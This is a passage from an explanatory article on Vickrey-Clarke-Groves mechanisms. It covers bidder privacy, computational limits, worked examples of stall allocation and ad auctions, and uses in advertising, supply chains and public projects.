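Other people can also learn from an honest report how much an agent is willing to pay. If Ann wins the lot for 30 dollars and everybody learns that she values it at 50, the neighbor whose land she has to cross can charge her up to 20 for access. She would then do better to bid less than 50. In an ascending auction, the others learn only that she was willing to pay more than 30.

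Michael Rothkopf, Thomas Teisberg and Edward Kahn argued in 1990 that Vickrey auctions were rare partly because bidders did not want to reveal information that could be used against them in later deals, and partly because they worried that the seller might invent a bid. Rothkopf listed further objections in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (2007). The loss of privacy can undermine the guarantee that honest reporting is optimal, because the proof assumes that an agent's report affects it only through the outcome and the transfer. That assumption fails if the report also weakens the agent's position in later deals.

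### Too many combinations

Reporting a type can also be too much work. With 20 items for sale, there are more than a million possible packages, and an agent may value each differently. In *Design Science*, Saijo (2004) criticizes mechanism designers for neglecting the effort this takes. He cites the disputed count of Florida's votes in 2000 as a sign that people find it hard to convey even a small part of their preferences.

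The planner has to find the best combination of packages, which can take impractically long when many of them overlap. To calculate the Clarke transfers, the planner also has to solve the problem again with each agent left out in turn. Using a shortcut can give agents a reason to misreport their values, as well as losing some of the surplus.

Suppose a market has 10 meters of space and three traders want stalls. The planner accepts traders in order of how much they offer per meter, as long as there is room for them:

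| | Meters needed | Value | Value per meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 6 | 66 | 11 |
| Ivo | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Jen | 5 | 50 | 10 |

The efficient choice is Ivo and Jen, for a surplus of 100. The shortcut instead picks Hana, which leaves no room for anyone else. If the planner calculates the Clarke transfers with the same shortcut, Hana has to pay 100 for a stall worth 66 to her, because Ivo and Jen would have had stalls without her. She would rather report 59, lose and pay nothing.

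Ivo also gains by lying. If he reports 60, he comes first, Hana no longer fits and Jen gets the remaining space. He pays 66 − 50 = 16 and gains 34. This lie makes the outcome efficient, but lies won't always do so when agents have to guess how to exploit a shortcut.

Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen showed that in auctions of packages, VCG payments keep agents truthful essentially only if the planner finds the exact best outcome within a range it fixed in advance. For example, a planner who considers only layouts with two five-meter stalls would pick Ivo and Jen. The range has to be small enough to search completely and may leave out much better outcomes.

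The planner could also keep the shortcut and change the payments. Daniel Lehmann, Liadan O'Callaghan and Yoav Shoham studied a rule for traders who each want one particular package, in which a winner pays the lowest value they could have reported and still won. Hana would pay 60 and gain 6, so she would have no reason to lie. But the surplus would be only 66, and the payments would no longer be Groves transfers.

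### Advertising, suppliers and public projects

Online advertising is the best-known use of VCG mechanisms. According to *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, Facebook uses one to allocate ad space. Hal Varian and Christopher Harris of Google reported in 2014 that the company used one for ads shown next to content on other publishers' sites. Platforms have the computing power to calculate the payments, and they run these auctions so often that advertisers can learn from many small results.

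Suppose a page has two ad spots that get 100 and 60 clicks a day, and three advertisers value a click at 5, 4 and 1 dollars. The efficient choice gives the top spot to the first advertiser and the other spot to the second. Without the first advertiser, the others would get 4 × 100 + 1 × 60 = 460 dollars of value. With it, they get 4 × 60 = 240 dollars, so its Clarke charge is 220 dollars, or 2.20 per click. The second advertiser pays 60 dollars, or 1 per click.

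Google's auction for search ads instead charged each advertiser roughly the next-highest bid for every click. Under that rule, the first advertiser would pay 4 dollars per click in the top spot and make a profit of 100 dollars. If it bid 3 dollars, it would fall to the second spot, pay 1 dollar per click and make 240 dollars. Advertisers therefore have a reason to bid less than their values.

Varian and Harris wrote that Google considered switching its search ads to VCG in 2002. The main obstacle was that advertisers would have had to raise their bids, and until they did, VCG would have charged them less than they were already paying. Google was also busy managing its fast-growing existing auction, and VCG was harder to explain.

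Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li (2026), in *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design*, propose a VCG mechanism for a retailer and its suppliers to plan deliveries together. Suppose that under the usual orders the retailer gets 100 and a supplier 40, while a joint plan would give them 90 and 70. The supplier pays the retailer 10 to make up for its loss, so the whole gain of 20 goes to the supplier. A fixed fee of 8 would give the retailer a share without changing which plan is best. But the retailer doesn't know the size of the gain in advance, and if it were only 6, the supplier would refuse and both would go back to the usual orders. Bergemann and colleagues suggest experimenting with different fees over time. Their paper reports no results from suppliers.

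Clarke designed his charges for public goods, but they have been used much less there. Saijo cites the economist Leif Johansen, who objected in 1977 that communities almost never provide public goods by asking people to reveal their preferences. According to Saijo, when Japanese authorities decide on public projects, they draft a plan, hold hearings attended mostly by opponents, revise the plan and send it to a council whose members they chose. Saijo argues that economists should study how well such procedures work before proposing to replace them.
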